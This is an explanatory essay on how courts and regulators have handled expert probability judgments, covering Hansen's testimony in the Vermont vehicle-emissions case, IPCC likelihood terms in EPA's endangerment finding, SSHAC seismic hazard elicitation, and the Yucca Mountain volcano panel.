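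### Why the judge let it in

The carmakers argued that Hansen's testimony met none of the *Daubert* factors. On testing, they complained that there had been no controlled experiment, but Sessions pointed out that they hadn't said what the experiment would be. He reasoned that the only conclusive test was to warm the planet by two or three degrees and see what happened, and he thought it "ridiculous" to exclude a forecast because the disaster hadn't arrived yet. The historical record and climate model results would have to suffice. He rejected the objection about error rates on similar grounds. A screening test for a disease should have an error rate, but nobody can easily assign one to a prediction about the future of the Earth, and he would not exclude a conclusion supported by evidence because it lacked one.

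Peer review was a closer question. Hansen's 2005 essay projecting a sea-level rise of at least six meters within a century was an editorial that had not been peer-reviewed. A peer-reviewed paper on his sea-level theory came out on 7 May 2007, four days after he testified. Sessions admitted that the opinions were "not extensively peer-reviewed" but gave Hansen credit for having held them long before the lawsuit.

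The ruling is weakest on general acceptance. The carmakers' own expert, the atmospheric scientist John Christy, accepted Hansen's premises that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the recent warming and that the climate's response can be out of proportion to its cause. But for the ice sheets themselves, Sessions cited a statement in an article that "current knowledge cannot rule out" a rise of several meters, which is much weaker than "virtually certain." The article does rebut the claim that Hansen had no scientific support, and general acceptance is only one factor, so this weakness did not require excluding his testimony. The opinion never applies the remaining factor, whether any standards control the expert's technique.

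The carmakers had a better argument about the size of Hansen's forecast. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimeters this century. Hansen's six meters was about ten times the top of that range. Sessions called the comparison misleading because the IPCC's figure included the effects of warmer water, mountain glaciers and ice flowing at its recent speed, but left out the collapse of ice sheets, which accounted for most of the rise Hansen predicted.

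He also found no "analytical gap" of the kind that led to the experts' exclusion in *Joiner*. That finding is debatable, because the ice that melted so fast at the end of the last ice age lay closer to the equator than Greenland does, so Hansen was extrapolating from one kind of ice sheet to another. Hansen answered that the older ice had melted under a much weaker warming influence than today's. He also had several past episodes and several sets of current measurements that supported his conclusion, whereas the human studies in *Joiner* didn't support the experts' conclusion at all.

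Sessions treated two objections to Hansen's testimony as matters of weight rather than admissibility. One was that the satellite measurements of ice mass covered only a few years, and the other was Christy's view that extra snowfall might make the ice sheets grow. The 2023 version of Rule 702 requires a judge to be more careful before treating thin data as a matter of weight, but the result would probably be the same today because Sessions had already found Hansen's facts sufficient without the satellite measurements.

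Sessions wrote that the rules' liberal approach to experts particularly suits a trial without a jury, because jurors may give an expert "unique weight" while a judge is used to evaluating experts. But he wrote this before turning to Hansen, and his findings on testing, error rates and peer review don't depend on the absence of a jury. That absence probably mattered more for relevance and prejudice. The Vermont trial wasn't about the danger of climate change, just as Musk's wasn't about the danger of AI. The legal question was whether one federal statute displaced rules adopted under another. Christy estimated that applying the limits nationwide would lower global temperature by about a hundredth of a degree by 2100, and Hansen did not contradict him. Sessions still found Hansen's testimony "valuable context," and he never weighed unfair prejudice in his ruling on Hansen. In a jury trial,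 a lawyer would surely have raised it. Apart from the question of juries, Hansen also differed from Russell because the forecast was his own and he could defend it under cross-examination.

Sessions was equally willing to accept expert judgment about car technology. K.G. Duleep, a consultant who testified for the state about what the technology could achieve, had described his first step as an "off-the-cuff estimate" based on experience, which he then checked with a simple model. He could not readily trace every number in that model to a source. Another engineer, Heywood, explained that most such models have components that depend on the modeler's judgment and "therefore cannot be sourced." Duleep had also destroyed his notes of interviews with carmakers, as he normally did, because he had promised them to release only combined figures. Sessions refused to exclude his testimony, partly because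 the interviews had changed only one estimate significantly.

Sessions ruled for Vermont. He held that Congress had meant California's standards to count as federal ones once federally approved, and that in any case the carmakers hadn't proved they couldn't comply. Hansen's forecast appears in the findings as background. The ruling is therefore good evidence that a judge can admit a contested forecast of enormous harm, but it isn't an example of such a forecast deciding a case.

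### How "very likely" became a number

The IPCC has its own way of stating such judgments. Teams of scientists review the published research on a question, agree on a finding, and attach a phrase from a fixed list. Each phrase stands for a range of probabilities. The US Environmental Protection Agency set out the main ones in a footnote to EPA's *Endangerment and Cause or Contribute Findings for Greenhouse Gases* (2009):

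| IPCC phrase | Probability, as EPA restated it |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | More than 99% |
| Very likely | 90 to 99% |
| Likely | 66 to 90% |
| Extremely unlikely | Less than 5% |

A second scale rates confidence that a statement is correct, from "medium" (about 5 chances in 10) to "very high" (at least 9 in 10).

The IPCC's 2007 report found that greenhouse gases from human activity had very likely (more than 90% probability) caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century. Scientists could not get that probability by counting past cases, because there is only one Earth and it has warmed this way once. The evidence came from the basic physics of heat-trapping gases, reconstructions of past temperatures, and computer models that could reproduce the warming only if they included human emissions. Statistics help in assessing each kind of evidence, but no formula combines the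 three into a single probability, so the IPCC's scientists had to judge whether it exceeded 90%. In 2001 the IPCC had called much the same claim only "likely."

A fixed list solves the problem O'Hagan found with his Heathrow drivers, for whom "almost sure" had no definite meaning. But the agreed phrase can hide disagreement. Suppose nine authors privately put a claim at 97% and the tenth puts it at 50%. Their average is 92.3%, or "very likely." Ten authors who all say 92% get the same phrase, so a reader can't tell the two panels apart.

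The IPCC's projected sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimeters left out rapid ice-sheet loss, which scientists didn't yet know how to model. The report disclosed the omission, but the range looked like a forecast of the whole rise, and the carmakers used it as one. Consensus lowered the published number in this case, because the report left out what its writers couldn't agree how to calculate. Critics of the IPCC usually suspect the opposite, that consensus exaggerates the danger.

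EPA defended the assessments mostly on their quality, arguing that they drew on thousands of studies, went through more review than any journal article, and had been accepted by the US government. Commenters wanted the agency to assess the science afresh. EPA answered that any new assessment would still have to give weight to the same reports, and that it had read the studies critics submitted and found nothing to change its conclusions. These are good reasons to think the IPCC's phrases were the best available, but they don't show how much the authors disagreed.

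### The finding, and what the appeals court said about it

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards for new vehicles if, in its "judgment," their emissions contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare." The Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants and that EPA had to decide whether they met this test or give a proper reason for not deciding. In December 2009 the agency found that six greenhouse gases met the test.

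The IPCC's probabilities supported only part of the endangerment finding. "Very likely" applied to the cause of the warming. For the resulting harms, such as heat deaths, floods and crop failures, EPA said it could not quantify every risk and that the Administrator was weighing them by judgment. According to the footnote, "likely" doesn't necessarily carry its IPCC meaning when EPA uses the word outside an IPCC statement. The agency also said it could find endangerment from a catastrophic harm "even if the likelihood is small," though it had to avoid speculative inquiries.

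States and industry groups sued. EPA had already refused one commenter's request for a formal hearing, so no lawyer ever questioned the IPCC's authors. That would have been a serious obstacle in a jury trial, but it did not trouble the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews most national environmental rules. In *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012), the challengers argued that the agency had handed its decision to the IPCC and two American scientific bodies. The court called this argument "little more than a semantic trick." It said EPA had examined how the reports were produced, read them, considered the comments and made its own decision, and did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" each time a scientific question came up.

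The challengers also pointed to mistakes in the IPCC's report. The court found two, a wrong figure for how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level and a misstatement of how fast Himalayan glaciers were shrinking. EPA had not relied on either, and the IPCC had drawn on around 18,000 peer-reviewed studies.

Texas led the challenge to EPA's failure to define what concentration of greenhouse gases, or how much climate change, was dangerous. Without a threshold, Texas argued, the finding was only a "subjective conviction." The court replied that the statute does not require one. It relied on its own decision in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), which upheld EPA's regulation of lead in gasoline even though the agency had given up trying to find a safe level of lead in the air. Under *Ethyl*, danger combines probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm can be enough. The *Ethyl* court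 also wrote that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided." Taken literally, if a 10% chance of 1,000 deaths justifies a rule, so does a 0.01% chance of a million deaths, since each equals 100 expected deaths. No court has said how large the product of probability and harm must be, and *Ethyl* says the balancing has reasonable limits.

Congress asked for a judgment, which is a strong reply to the complaint that the numbers are only judgments. It also means the judges never had to decide whether "very likely" was right. They said they would not re-weigh the evidence, and that uncertainty would excuse EPA from acting only if it was too profound for any reasoned judgment. If the panel had said only "likely", that might well have been enough.

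### The repeal

EPA repealed the finding in February 2026. The first challenge reached the D.C. Circuit on 18 February, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026), a blog post that supports the repeal. In April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for the main arguments. Chemnick's *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (2026) reported in June that environmental and health groups were contesting the procedure EPA had used. On 15 August, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a guest post on Watts Up With That?, a blog critical of climate regulation, complained that the court had still not decided the motions or scheduled the main briefs.

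In one of those motions, filed on 29 July, about 20 states, along with cities and environmental groups, object to EPA's choice of experts. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes the motion at length. The challengers say that EPA relied in its proposal on a draft report from a "cherry-picked" Climate Working Group, then claimed in the final rule not to rely on the report and substituted a new analysis the public had never seen. In 2012, the finding's opponents said that EPA had trusted the wrong panel. Menton defends the group's members as leading scientists and lists them, including John Christy, the carmakers' expert in Vermont.

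The new analysis supports EPA's claim that regulating vehicle emissions would be "futile." Christy made a similar point in 2007 with his estimate of a hundredth of a degree. EPA rejected that kind of argument in 2009, saying that whether the cure is worse than the illness is a different question from whether there is an illness. The D.C. Circuit agreed in 2012 that the effectiveness of later regulation is irrelevant to the endangerment decision.

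## Earthquake hazard at nuclear plants

Engineers who design a nuclear plant need a number for how hard the ground may shake, whereas EPA could regulate vehicle emissions based on a phrase like "very likely." East of the Rocky Mountains, the record of past earthquakes is too short to provide that number. Large earthquakes are rare there, and geologists don't fully understand what causes them. One wrecked much of Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. About a century later, the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, that another might strike Charleston or somewhere else on the eastern seaboard.

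Two groups then estimated the hazard at the region's nuclear plants. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, covered 69 sites. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund, covered most of the same ones. Each had to estimate where and how often earthquakes of various sizes start, and how much the shaking weakens on its way to the plant. Livermore interviewed individual experts on both questions. EPRI had teams of geoscientists answer the first and its own analysts answer the second by weighting several models.

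### Two answers for the same plants

The National Research Council explained in a 1997 review that the two studies ranked the plants in roughly the same order of danger. But Livermore's figures were consistently higher. Its mean estimates of the annual chance of a given level of shaking could be orders of magnitude above the other study's, though the medians were much closer.

Means and medians can differ this much because the mean of numbers that span several orders of magnitude depends almost entirely on the largest. Suppose four experts put the annual chance of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth puts it at 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 500, which is 200 times the first four experts' estimate and one-fifth of the other expert's.

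Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) write in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that in some studies one outlier's indefensibly high probability outweighed everyone else's. They describe an expert who gave a probability of 1 to earthquakes of intensity XII throughout the northwestern United States. Intensity XII, the highest on the Modified Mercalli scale, means total destruction.

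According to the documented explanation, one such person was not the only cause of the gap between Livermore and EPRI. Livermore's first investigation, in 1987, found three technical differences. The groups had counted earthquakes down to different minimum sizes and used different ground-motion models, and only Livermore had corrected for local site conditions. These differences accounted for the numerical gap but didn't explain why competent people had chosen such different inputs. Livermore's researchers later concluded that the problem was how the studies had elicited the experts' answers, and allowing for this reduced the gap to small factors. Budnitz and colleagues write that no completely satisfactory explanation ever emerged, but they agree that procedure mattered more than geology.

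This result is uncomfortable for a regulator because two respected groups worked from much the same data, yet the hazard they reported depended heavily on how the experts were interviewed.

### The 1997 guidelines

In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz. Some of those involved wanted the committee to reconcile the two studies. Its seven members chose instead to write a procedure that different groups could follow to get comparable results.

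Under the committee's procedure, a study should represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that the informed technical community would reach if the whole community did the study. The center is roughly the best estimate, the body is where most of the credible interpretations lie, and the range includes unlikely ones that a competent scientist could still defend. The panel therefore serves as a sample of that community. Its members do not vote on which model is correct, and a model that most of them doubt can still keep some weight.

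Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four kinds of consensus among experts. Experts might all accept the same model, or all give the same probabilities. They might agree only that a combined distribution fairly represents the panel, or that it fairly represents their whole field. Budnitz and colleagues seek the last kind, which they consider potentially the easiest to reach, because two scientists who will never agree about the Charleston earthquake may still agree on how divided their colleagues are.

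The committee also requires a named person or small team, called the technical integrator, to take intellectual responsibility for the combined distribution and be able to defend it. An analyst may not simply average other people's numbers. Musk's lawyers had nobody in that position for the extinction probabilities that Stuart Russell cited but declined to adopt.

The integrator draws on people in three other roles. In the committee's example of a bridge in southeastern Illinois, a geologist who has mapped the nearby faults is a *resource expert*, who supplies data and methods. A scientist who believes that large earthquakes hit the Wabash Valley every 250 to 500 years is a *proponent*, who should argue for that view and face challenges to it. An *evaluator* listens to the proponents, questions their evidence and assigns weights to their models. The same person may fill more than one role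 but has to keep them separate, because a proponent acting as an evaluator is likely to give their preferred model a weight of 100%.

How much of this a study needs depends on how contested the question is, how much it affects the result and how much money the sponsor has.

| Level | What happens | Who weights the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The integrator reads the literature | The integrator |
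| 2 | The integrator also contacts proponents and resource experts | The integrator |
| 3 | Proponents and resource experts debate each other in front of the integrator | The integrator |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators studies the evidence and debates it | Each evaluator, after which a facilitator combines their judgments |

At Level 4 each evaluator first gives their own estimate, with its uncertainty, and then estimates what the whole community would say if it had the same information and had taken part in the same discussions. The facilitator compares the two to see how typical the evaluators think their own views are. The committee tested its ideas in two workshops on ground motion and found that some of the experts' disagreements were unintended. At the end, one participant remarked, "It is astonishing how much everyone now agrees."

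Another safeguard is peer review that starts before the results exist. Reviewers who see only a final report can catch a bad calculation, but by then they can do little about a badly chosen panel. In *participatory* review, reviewers follow the project from early on, and the team has to answer them as it goes. The committee admits that reviewers who have helped to steer a study are less independent of it.

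### A small logic tree

The integrator's weights go into a logic tree, a diagram that branches wherever experts disagree about which model is right. The weights represent *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, such as not knowing how far shaking carries through eastern rock. More research could reduce it. The calculation on each branch includes *aleatory* uncertainty, the scatter that would remain even with the right model, since two earthquakes of the same size at the same distance still shake a site differently.

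Here is an invented example. A plant's owner wants to know how often the ground will shake harder than 0.3 g, or three-tenths of the acceleration of gravity. There are two models of where earthquakes start:

- **Local (weight 80%):** large earthquakes stay near the site of the historical one, and one comes within reach of the plant every 1,000 years.
- **Regional (weight 20%):** they can strike anywhere along the coast, and one comes within reach of the plant every 100 years.

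There are also two ground-motion models. In the first (weight 90%) shaking fades quickly with distance, and each earthquake has a 1% chance of exceeding 0.3 g at the plant. In the second (weight 10%) it fades slowly, and the chance is 30%. On each branch,

annual frequency of exceedance = earthquakes per year × chance that each one exceeds 0.3 g

| Branch | Weight | Annual frequency | Weight × frequency |
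| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local, fades quickly | 72% | 0.00001 | 0.0000072 |
| Local, fades slowly | 8% | 0.0003 | 0.000024 |
| Regional, fades quickly | 18% | 0.0001 | 0.000018 |
| Regional, fades slowly | 2% | 0.003 | 0.00006 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.000109** |

The mean annual frequency of exceedance is about 1 in 9,200. In a real study, the sum covers every source, magnitude and distance, and the logic tree can have thousands of branches. If earthquakes arrive at random, the chance of at least one exceedance in t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the annual frequency. Over 40 years of operation, the chance is 0.44%.

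The last branch has a weight of 2% but contributes 55% of the mean. The median is 1 in 100,000, the first branch's value, and the mean is about eleven times higher. If the integrator deletes the last branch and rescales the others, the mean falls to 1 in 20,000. Halving the weight on the slow-fading model instead, from 10% to 5%, lowers the mean to about 1 in 14,600, though few seismologists could explain why they had said 10% and not 5%.

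If the integrator really believes in the 2%, the mean is still the integrator's overall probability. But someone who sees only the mean can't tell whether it reflects a widely shared estimate or a remote possibility with a very high number attached. Budnitz and colleagues advise against reporting only the average when the uncertainty is very large. The tree is also useful in a dispute because a lawyer on either side can see that the argument should be about the slow-fading model and can ask what supports its weight.

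### The lone expert

The committee's default is to weight panel members equally. It tries to justify this by choosing the panel carefully, whereas the Cooke protocol relies on test scores. If one of five evaluators holds a view that nobody else finds defensible, equal weighting would give that view a weight of 1/5, and the facilitator must decide whether to reduce it. Budnitz and colleagues answer that the panel represents a larger community, so if the outlier concedes being the only one in a hundred specialists to hold the view, the right weight might be 1/100.

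If the fifth expert in the earlier example gets a weight of 1/100, the mean drops from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 9,100, but that expert still accounts for 91% of it. Only a weight close to zero would remove that expert's influence, and a facilitator would need a scientific reason to assign one, beyond the fact that the other experts disagree.

The advice is also lopsided, because the committee sees no reason to spend time reducing the weight of an expert whose estimate is below average, since this hardly changes the mean. The mathematics is correct, but in practice the experts who have their weight reduced will be those who warn of greater danger, under guidelines that the utilities' own research institute helped pay for. To guard against abuse, the outlier gets every chance to defend the position before the panel and the peer reviewers, and the facilitator must document the reasons for the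 final weights.

### What the National Research Council thought

The National Research Council's panel followed the committee's work for about two years and sent it detailed comments on a draft, so its review was independent but not wholly detached. The panel liked the idea of a skilled facilitator and thought the committee's most important message was that careful choice of experts and well-run discussion improve the result.

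The National Research Council found the full procedure costly and the guidelines slanted toward it, even though the committee had said that most questions don't need a Level 4 panel. It also criticized the guidelines for not describing the simpler methods that they acknowledged may be adequate for less critical buildings. The Council's panel found some of the statistics more sophisticated than the data justified, and suggested that combining opinions by judgment may be at least as valid as using a formula. The panel had also asked the committee to show how it drew its lessons from earlier studies, and complained that the final version cited only the Livermore and EPRI studies, although the guidelines ask others to record their reasoning.

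The panel's most damaging doubt, stated in a single sentence, was whether experts can truly assess the view of their whole community on every relevant issue. If they can't, the evaluators' second answer is a guess about what their colleagues think, and the weight of 1/100 has little support. The NRC's later seismic guidance defines the target as the center, body and range of technically defensible interpretations. An integrator can work toward that by examining the evidence, without having to know what the whole community thinks.

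### How binding the guidelines are

Federal siting rules require an investigation of a reactor site's geology and seismology. They also require that uncertainty in the design earthquake be addressed through an appropriate analysis, such as a probabilistic hazard analysis. *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (Kammerer and Ake 2012) describes the 1997 guidelines as the NRC's response to those requirements.

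The guidelines are not legally binding. NRC publications of this kind carry a standard notice that legal requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licenses and orders. Much of the guidelines' practical influence comes from Regulatory Guide 1.208, issued in 2007. A regulatory guide describes a method that the NRC's staff will accept, and an applicant who uses a different method must persuade the staff that it satisfies the rules. Guide 1.208 derives the design earthquake from mean hazard, starting with the shaking whose mean annual frequency is 1 in 10,000. In the invented example, that level is slightly more than 0.3 g, largely because of the 2% branch.

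In March 2012, a year after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the NRC formally asked the owners of every operating US reactor to re-evaluate their earthquake hazard with current methods. Plants in the West were to use SSHAC Level 3 studies. Plants farther east could use a regional model of earthquake sources that a Level 3 project had just completed.

The 1997 committee devoted most of its advice to Level 4, but practice has moved toward Level 3. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes an acceptable way to do the hazard study that Regulatory Guide 1.208 recommends. It strengthens the instructions for Level 3, which by then had an extensive record, and tightens the framework for deciding when to update an old study. The committee had hoped that results would stay stable for five to ten years. Studies in Canada,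 Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan have also used the SSHAC process. Level 3 has no panel of evaluators whose answers must be averaged. The lone expert instead becomes a proponent whose model the integrators can weight, so much more depends on who the integrators are.

These documents may change. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale, with final rules due within 18 months. Anyone preparing an application or a challenge should check the current text of the siting rules and the guides before relying on them.

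### General guidance, and how it worked in trials

The NRC also uses expert judgment to estimate, for example, how often pipes break and control-room operators make mistakes. In 2011 its commissioners told the staff to write guidance to make this use more consistent. The staff released a first version in 2016, and the NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* followed in November 2024. It adapts, but does not replace, the SSHAC process and an earlier procedure for nuclear waste.

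Under the guidance, elicitation is a last resort. Staff should collect data if they can, and they should never choose elicitation just to save money. If a licensee's evidence about a critical safety system is incomplete, the reviewer should ask the licensee for the missing information and may not substitute judgment for it.

The ten steps are close to those O'Hagan describes, spread over as many as three workshops. At the first, the experts examine the data but may not interpret them yet. At the second, each expert gives a judgment and defends it. Integrators then combine the judgments and present the result at the third, where the experts can object. Experts must speak for themselves, not their employers, and should be free of conflicts of interest "to the extent practical." That wording allows some conflicts, since most specialists in the industry have worked for somebody with a stake.

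The role of proponents has changed since the 1997 SSHAC guidelines, under which a proponent argues for a model while others weigh it. In the general guidance, proponents supply the judgments that the integrators combine. This requires fewer people, but a proponent must both argue for an estimate and revise it fairly in light of the others' estimates. The NRC acknowledges that people find it hard to switch completely between roles.

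Its treatment of outliers is better. The final documentation must preserve each expert's answer and explain how the integrators handled outlying answers. If the answers are too far apart for a single figure to represent them, the output should include each significantly different view, so that users can see the results under the extreme ones. An agency that did this could explain in court how it had used the estimate of the expert who said 30%, if a challenger asked.

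The staff tried a draft on three projects:

| Question | Experts | What the team changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How likely is a fire-damaged cable to set off equipment by itself? | 4 proponents, 3 resource experts, 4 integrators | Added to the Level 2 process |
| How often do reactor crews make particular errors? | 4 proponents, 6 resource experts, 1 integrator | Held two workshops |
| How often do certain valves leak badly enough to lose cooling water outside the reactor's containment? | 6 experts who were both proponents and resource experts | Replaced the first workshop with video interviews |

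None of the three projects followed a SSHAC level exactly, so the final guidance drops fixed levels and lets each team scale the effort to the importance of the question. One of the more mundane lessons is that people are usually too tired to be useful after three days of concentrated work. The guidance calls for peer review in every elicitation, but the valve project tested this only weakly because it had no formal peer reviewer and one of the guidance's authors filled in.

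The staff also reported that past elicitations often had trouble making sure the experts were all answering the same question. Budnitz and colleagues give an example from a study of the Peach Bottom reactor in Pennsylvania. Analysts asked for the pressure at which the containment building would fail, and each reviewer understood the question somewhat differently. It could mean the single true failure pressure, with probabilities expressing uncertainty about it, or the fraction of similar buildings that would fail at each pressure. These questions have different answers, so averaging the responses gives a correct answer to neither.

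Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, tested whether the process works at a small scale. They wanted advice on estimating whether operators would have time to finish an emergency task. Four NRC specialists and two from industry met online for two and a half hours, and two more people from industry replied by email. The project had no money for participatory review. The researchers concluded that even at this scale the guidance gave them a structured way to reduce bias with little extra effort. But they asked for experience and good practice rather than numbers, so their trial doesn't show that a small elicitation would produce a trustworthy probability.

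Even after a flawless elicitation, the decision-maker faces the hard question of how much weight to give the experts' estimate relative to test results, operating records or a competing model. The NRC calls this decision-making under uncertainty and leaves it outside the scope of the guidance.

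## The chance of a volcano at Yucca Mountain, and the rule for expert judgment at WIPP

The US Department of Energy (DOE) planned to bury spent nuclear fuel at Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert. Expert estimates determined whether DOE had to study the possibility of a volcanic eruption through the repository, which could carry waste to the surface. Lathrop Wells, a small volcano about 20 kilometers to the south, erupted 80,000 years ago (Hinze, Marsh and colleagues, 2008, *Evaluating Igneous Activity at Yucca Mountain*).

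Federal rules let DOE ignore any event with less than one chance in 10,000 of happening in 10,000 years. Spread evenly over that period, the cutoff is

1/10,000 ÷ 10,000 years = 1 in 100 million per year

In 1996 a panel of ten experts put the chance of magma entering the repository at 1.5 in 100 million per year, or about 1 in 6,700 over 10,000 years. Apted, Kozak and Kessler wrote in *Potential Igneous Processes Relevant to the Yucca Mountain Repository* that this probability was "just high enough that dose consequences must be estimated." Because it exceeded the cutoff, DOE had to estimate the radiation doses from an eruption and count them, weighted by their probability, in its safety case, but the site was not disqualified.

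### Ten experts and a cutoff

*Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) describes how a DOE contractor ran the panel, drawing on the SSHAC process for earthquakes. The work took about 18 months and included four workshops, two field trips to nearby volcanoes and a private interview with each expert. Five members came from universities and two from the US Geological Survey. Nearly all the members were new to the site's data.

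Each expert had to judge how often volcanic events happen in the region, where they happen, and how far their dikes reach. A dike is a sheet of magma that forces its way through a crack, and it can run for kilometers. The analysts divided the region into one-kilometer squares and calculated

annual frequency = sum over all squares of (events per year in the square × chance that an event there reaches the repository)

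Suppose, in round numbers, that the region has three volcanic events per million years and that one in 200 would send a dike through the repository. The yearly chance of that is then 1.5 in 100 million. If only one in 300 would, the chance is exactly 1 in 100 million, and an expert who chose a lower fraction would put volcanoes below the cutoff. A handful of old volcanoes is too little evidence to tell one in 200 from one in 300.

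*Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* gives each expert's own mean:

| Expert | Chances in 100 million per year |
| --- | --- |
| Wendell Duffield | 0.16 |
| Alexander McBirney | 0.43 |
| George Walker | 0.58 |
| Mel Kuntz | 0.99 |
| Bruce Crowe | 1.1 |
| Richard Carlson | 1.4 |
| Richard Fisher | 1.8 |
| Michael Sheridan | 1.8 |
| William Hackett | 3.0 |
| George Thompson | 3.3 |
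| **Equal-weight average** | **1.5** |

Four of the ten experts' estimates were below the cutoff, Kuntz's by 1%. Thompson's estimate is about 20 times Duffield's. Much of the disagreement was over Crater Flat, a valley next to the mountain that contains several volcanoes. Duffield thought future eruptions would mostly stay there, and he relied heavily on the most recent past. Experts whose models included activity spreading from Crater Flat toward the mountain got higher estimates. Thompson also allowed for the possibility that there were as many undiscovered past events as known ones.

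The average is 50% above the cutoff, but other reasonable choices would have brought it much closer to the cutoff or below it. The geometric mean of the ten figures is 1.07. If the analysts had treated each volcano as a point instead of a dike, the average would have been 0.57, although dikes are real and the experts had good reason to include them. A smaller panel could also have changed the result, since 25 of the 252 possible five-member panels drawn from these ten experts have an average below the cutoff.

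The analysts ran a test of this kind by recalculating the result for smaller panels and for 1,000 simulated panels of ten. They concluded that repeating the exercise would probably not give a significantly different answer. That conclusion is fair if differences are judged against the study's 90% range, which runs from 0.05 to 4.9 in 100 million, but it is less reassuring if they are judged against a cutoff inside that range. More experts would not have narrowed the range much, because differences between experts accounted for only about a third of the variance. The rest was each expert's own stated uncertainty, the largest part of which came from estimating a rate from so few eruptions.

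Geologists have found no dike in the planned footprint, which is useful evidence against the highest published estimates. At a constant rate of 1 in a million per year, about ten dikes should have cut through the footprint in the last 10 million years. But the lack of dikes hardly favors 1 in 100 million per year over 1.5 in 100 million, because the chance of finding none is 90% at the first rate and 86% at the second.

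The cutoff makes this uncertainty matter more than it should. If the estimated chance of an eruption is 1.1 in 100 million, DOE must count the full consequences, weighted by that probability, but if the estimate is 0.9 in 100 million, DOE may leave them out entirely.

DOE later restated the average as 1.6 or 1.7 in 100 million. In a fact sheet, its Yucca Mountain Project told the public that the chance was "one in 63 million per year" and that the chance of no disruption was 99.9999984% per year. The rules eventually required DOE to consider volcanoes for a million years, and over that period the same rate gives a chance of about 1.6%. Coppersmith and Perman state that the 1996 experts made no formal assessment beyond 10,000 years, so the million-year figure extends the rate well past the period the panel formally assessed.

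### What the NRC staff wanted from an elicitation

The NRC would have had to license the repository, and its staff had complained in 1989 that DOE's plans relied too heavily on experts as a substitute for data. Its guidance came from Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996), in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, also known as NUREG-1563. They advise considering a formal elicitation when at least one of these conditions holds:

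- DOE can't reasonably obtain the data or do the analysis
- the uncertainty is large and affects whether the site meets the rules
- more than one model fits the data
- someone has to judge whether a deliberately pessimistic assumption is pessimistic enough

The first condition also covers cases where the technology exists. For example, drilling enough holes to learn everything about a site could ruin it as a repository. DOE could also take cost and schedule into account, which is a looser standard than the one in the NRC's 2024 guidance.

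The staff published draft guidance in February 1996 and the final version in November. DOE's contractor finished the volcano study in June, so the study's organizers had the draft to work from. Their panel went through all nine steps.

| Step | What the guidance asks for | What the volcano study did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Define the objective | Say how DOE will use the judgments | Asked for the annual frequency of magma entering the repository |
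| 2. Choose experts | Diverse views, public names, disclosed conflicts | Ten earth scientists, including Crowe, who had studied the site's volcanism for DOE |
| 3. Break down the question | Simpler, precise sub-questions | Separated the timing of events, their location and the size of dikes |
| 4. Share information | The same balanced material for everyone | Circulated papers and data, and took the panel into the field |
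| 5. Train | Probability, practice and common biases | Held training at the third workshop |
| 6. Elicit | A private interview with each expert, including reasons | Interviewed each expert before the fourth workshop |
| 7. Give feedback | Show experts their results and record any revisions | Let experts challenge each other and told them which assumptions mattered most |
| 8. Combine | Keep every individual answer and show the effect of outliers | Used equal weights and published all ten distributions |
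| 9. Document | Record what the team did, why, and who did it | Had each expert write and sign a summary |

The second step departs from some earlier practice. In a major NRC study of reactor accidents, experts could remain anonymous if they wished. Under NUREG-1563 they must be willing to put their names to their judgments, so an opponent knows whom to question. Conflicts of interest don't disqualify an expert, but the organizers should balance the panel. Reviewers had criticized DOE for relying almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors.

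The volcano study is most open to attack at Step 8. Its organizers intended from the start to weight the experts equally, and they designed the process to justify doing so. They set criteria for removing a member who didn't do the work, and asked each expert to agree that the others' interpretations were valid alternatives. At the last workshop they also asked the panel whether its range of views fairly represented the wider informed community. The panel said yes, but it's hard to imagine a panel saying no, and the National Research Council doubted that experts could make this judgment.

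DOE could depart from the steps if it explained why, and NRC's staff would review even informal judgments if the reasoning was clear. But the staff guaranteed nothing to DOE for following every step, because a licensing board, the panel of judges that would hear objections, could give an elicitation whatever weight it chose. The staff said it couldn't predict what that weight would be. Nevada, which opposed the repository, had few objections to the procedure. In a letter of May 1996, the Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects (1996) called the draft generally responsive to its concerns about DOE's own guidelines.

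### New data and an unfinished hearing

NUREG-1563 also says that if new information could change the experts' opinions before DOE applies for a license, DOE should re-examine the elicitation and update it as appropriate. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* describes new information of this kind, an aerial magnetic survey completed in 1999 that suggested there might be more buried volcanoes near the site than geologists had known. The 1996 panel had allowed for a few buried volcanoes.

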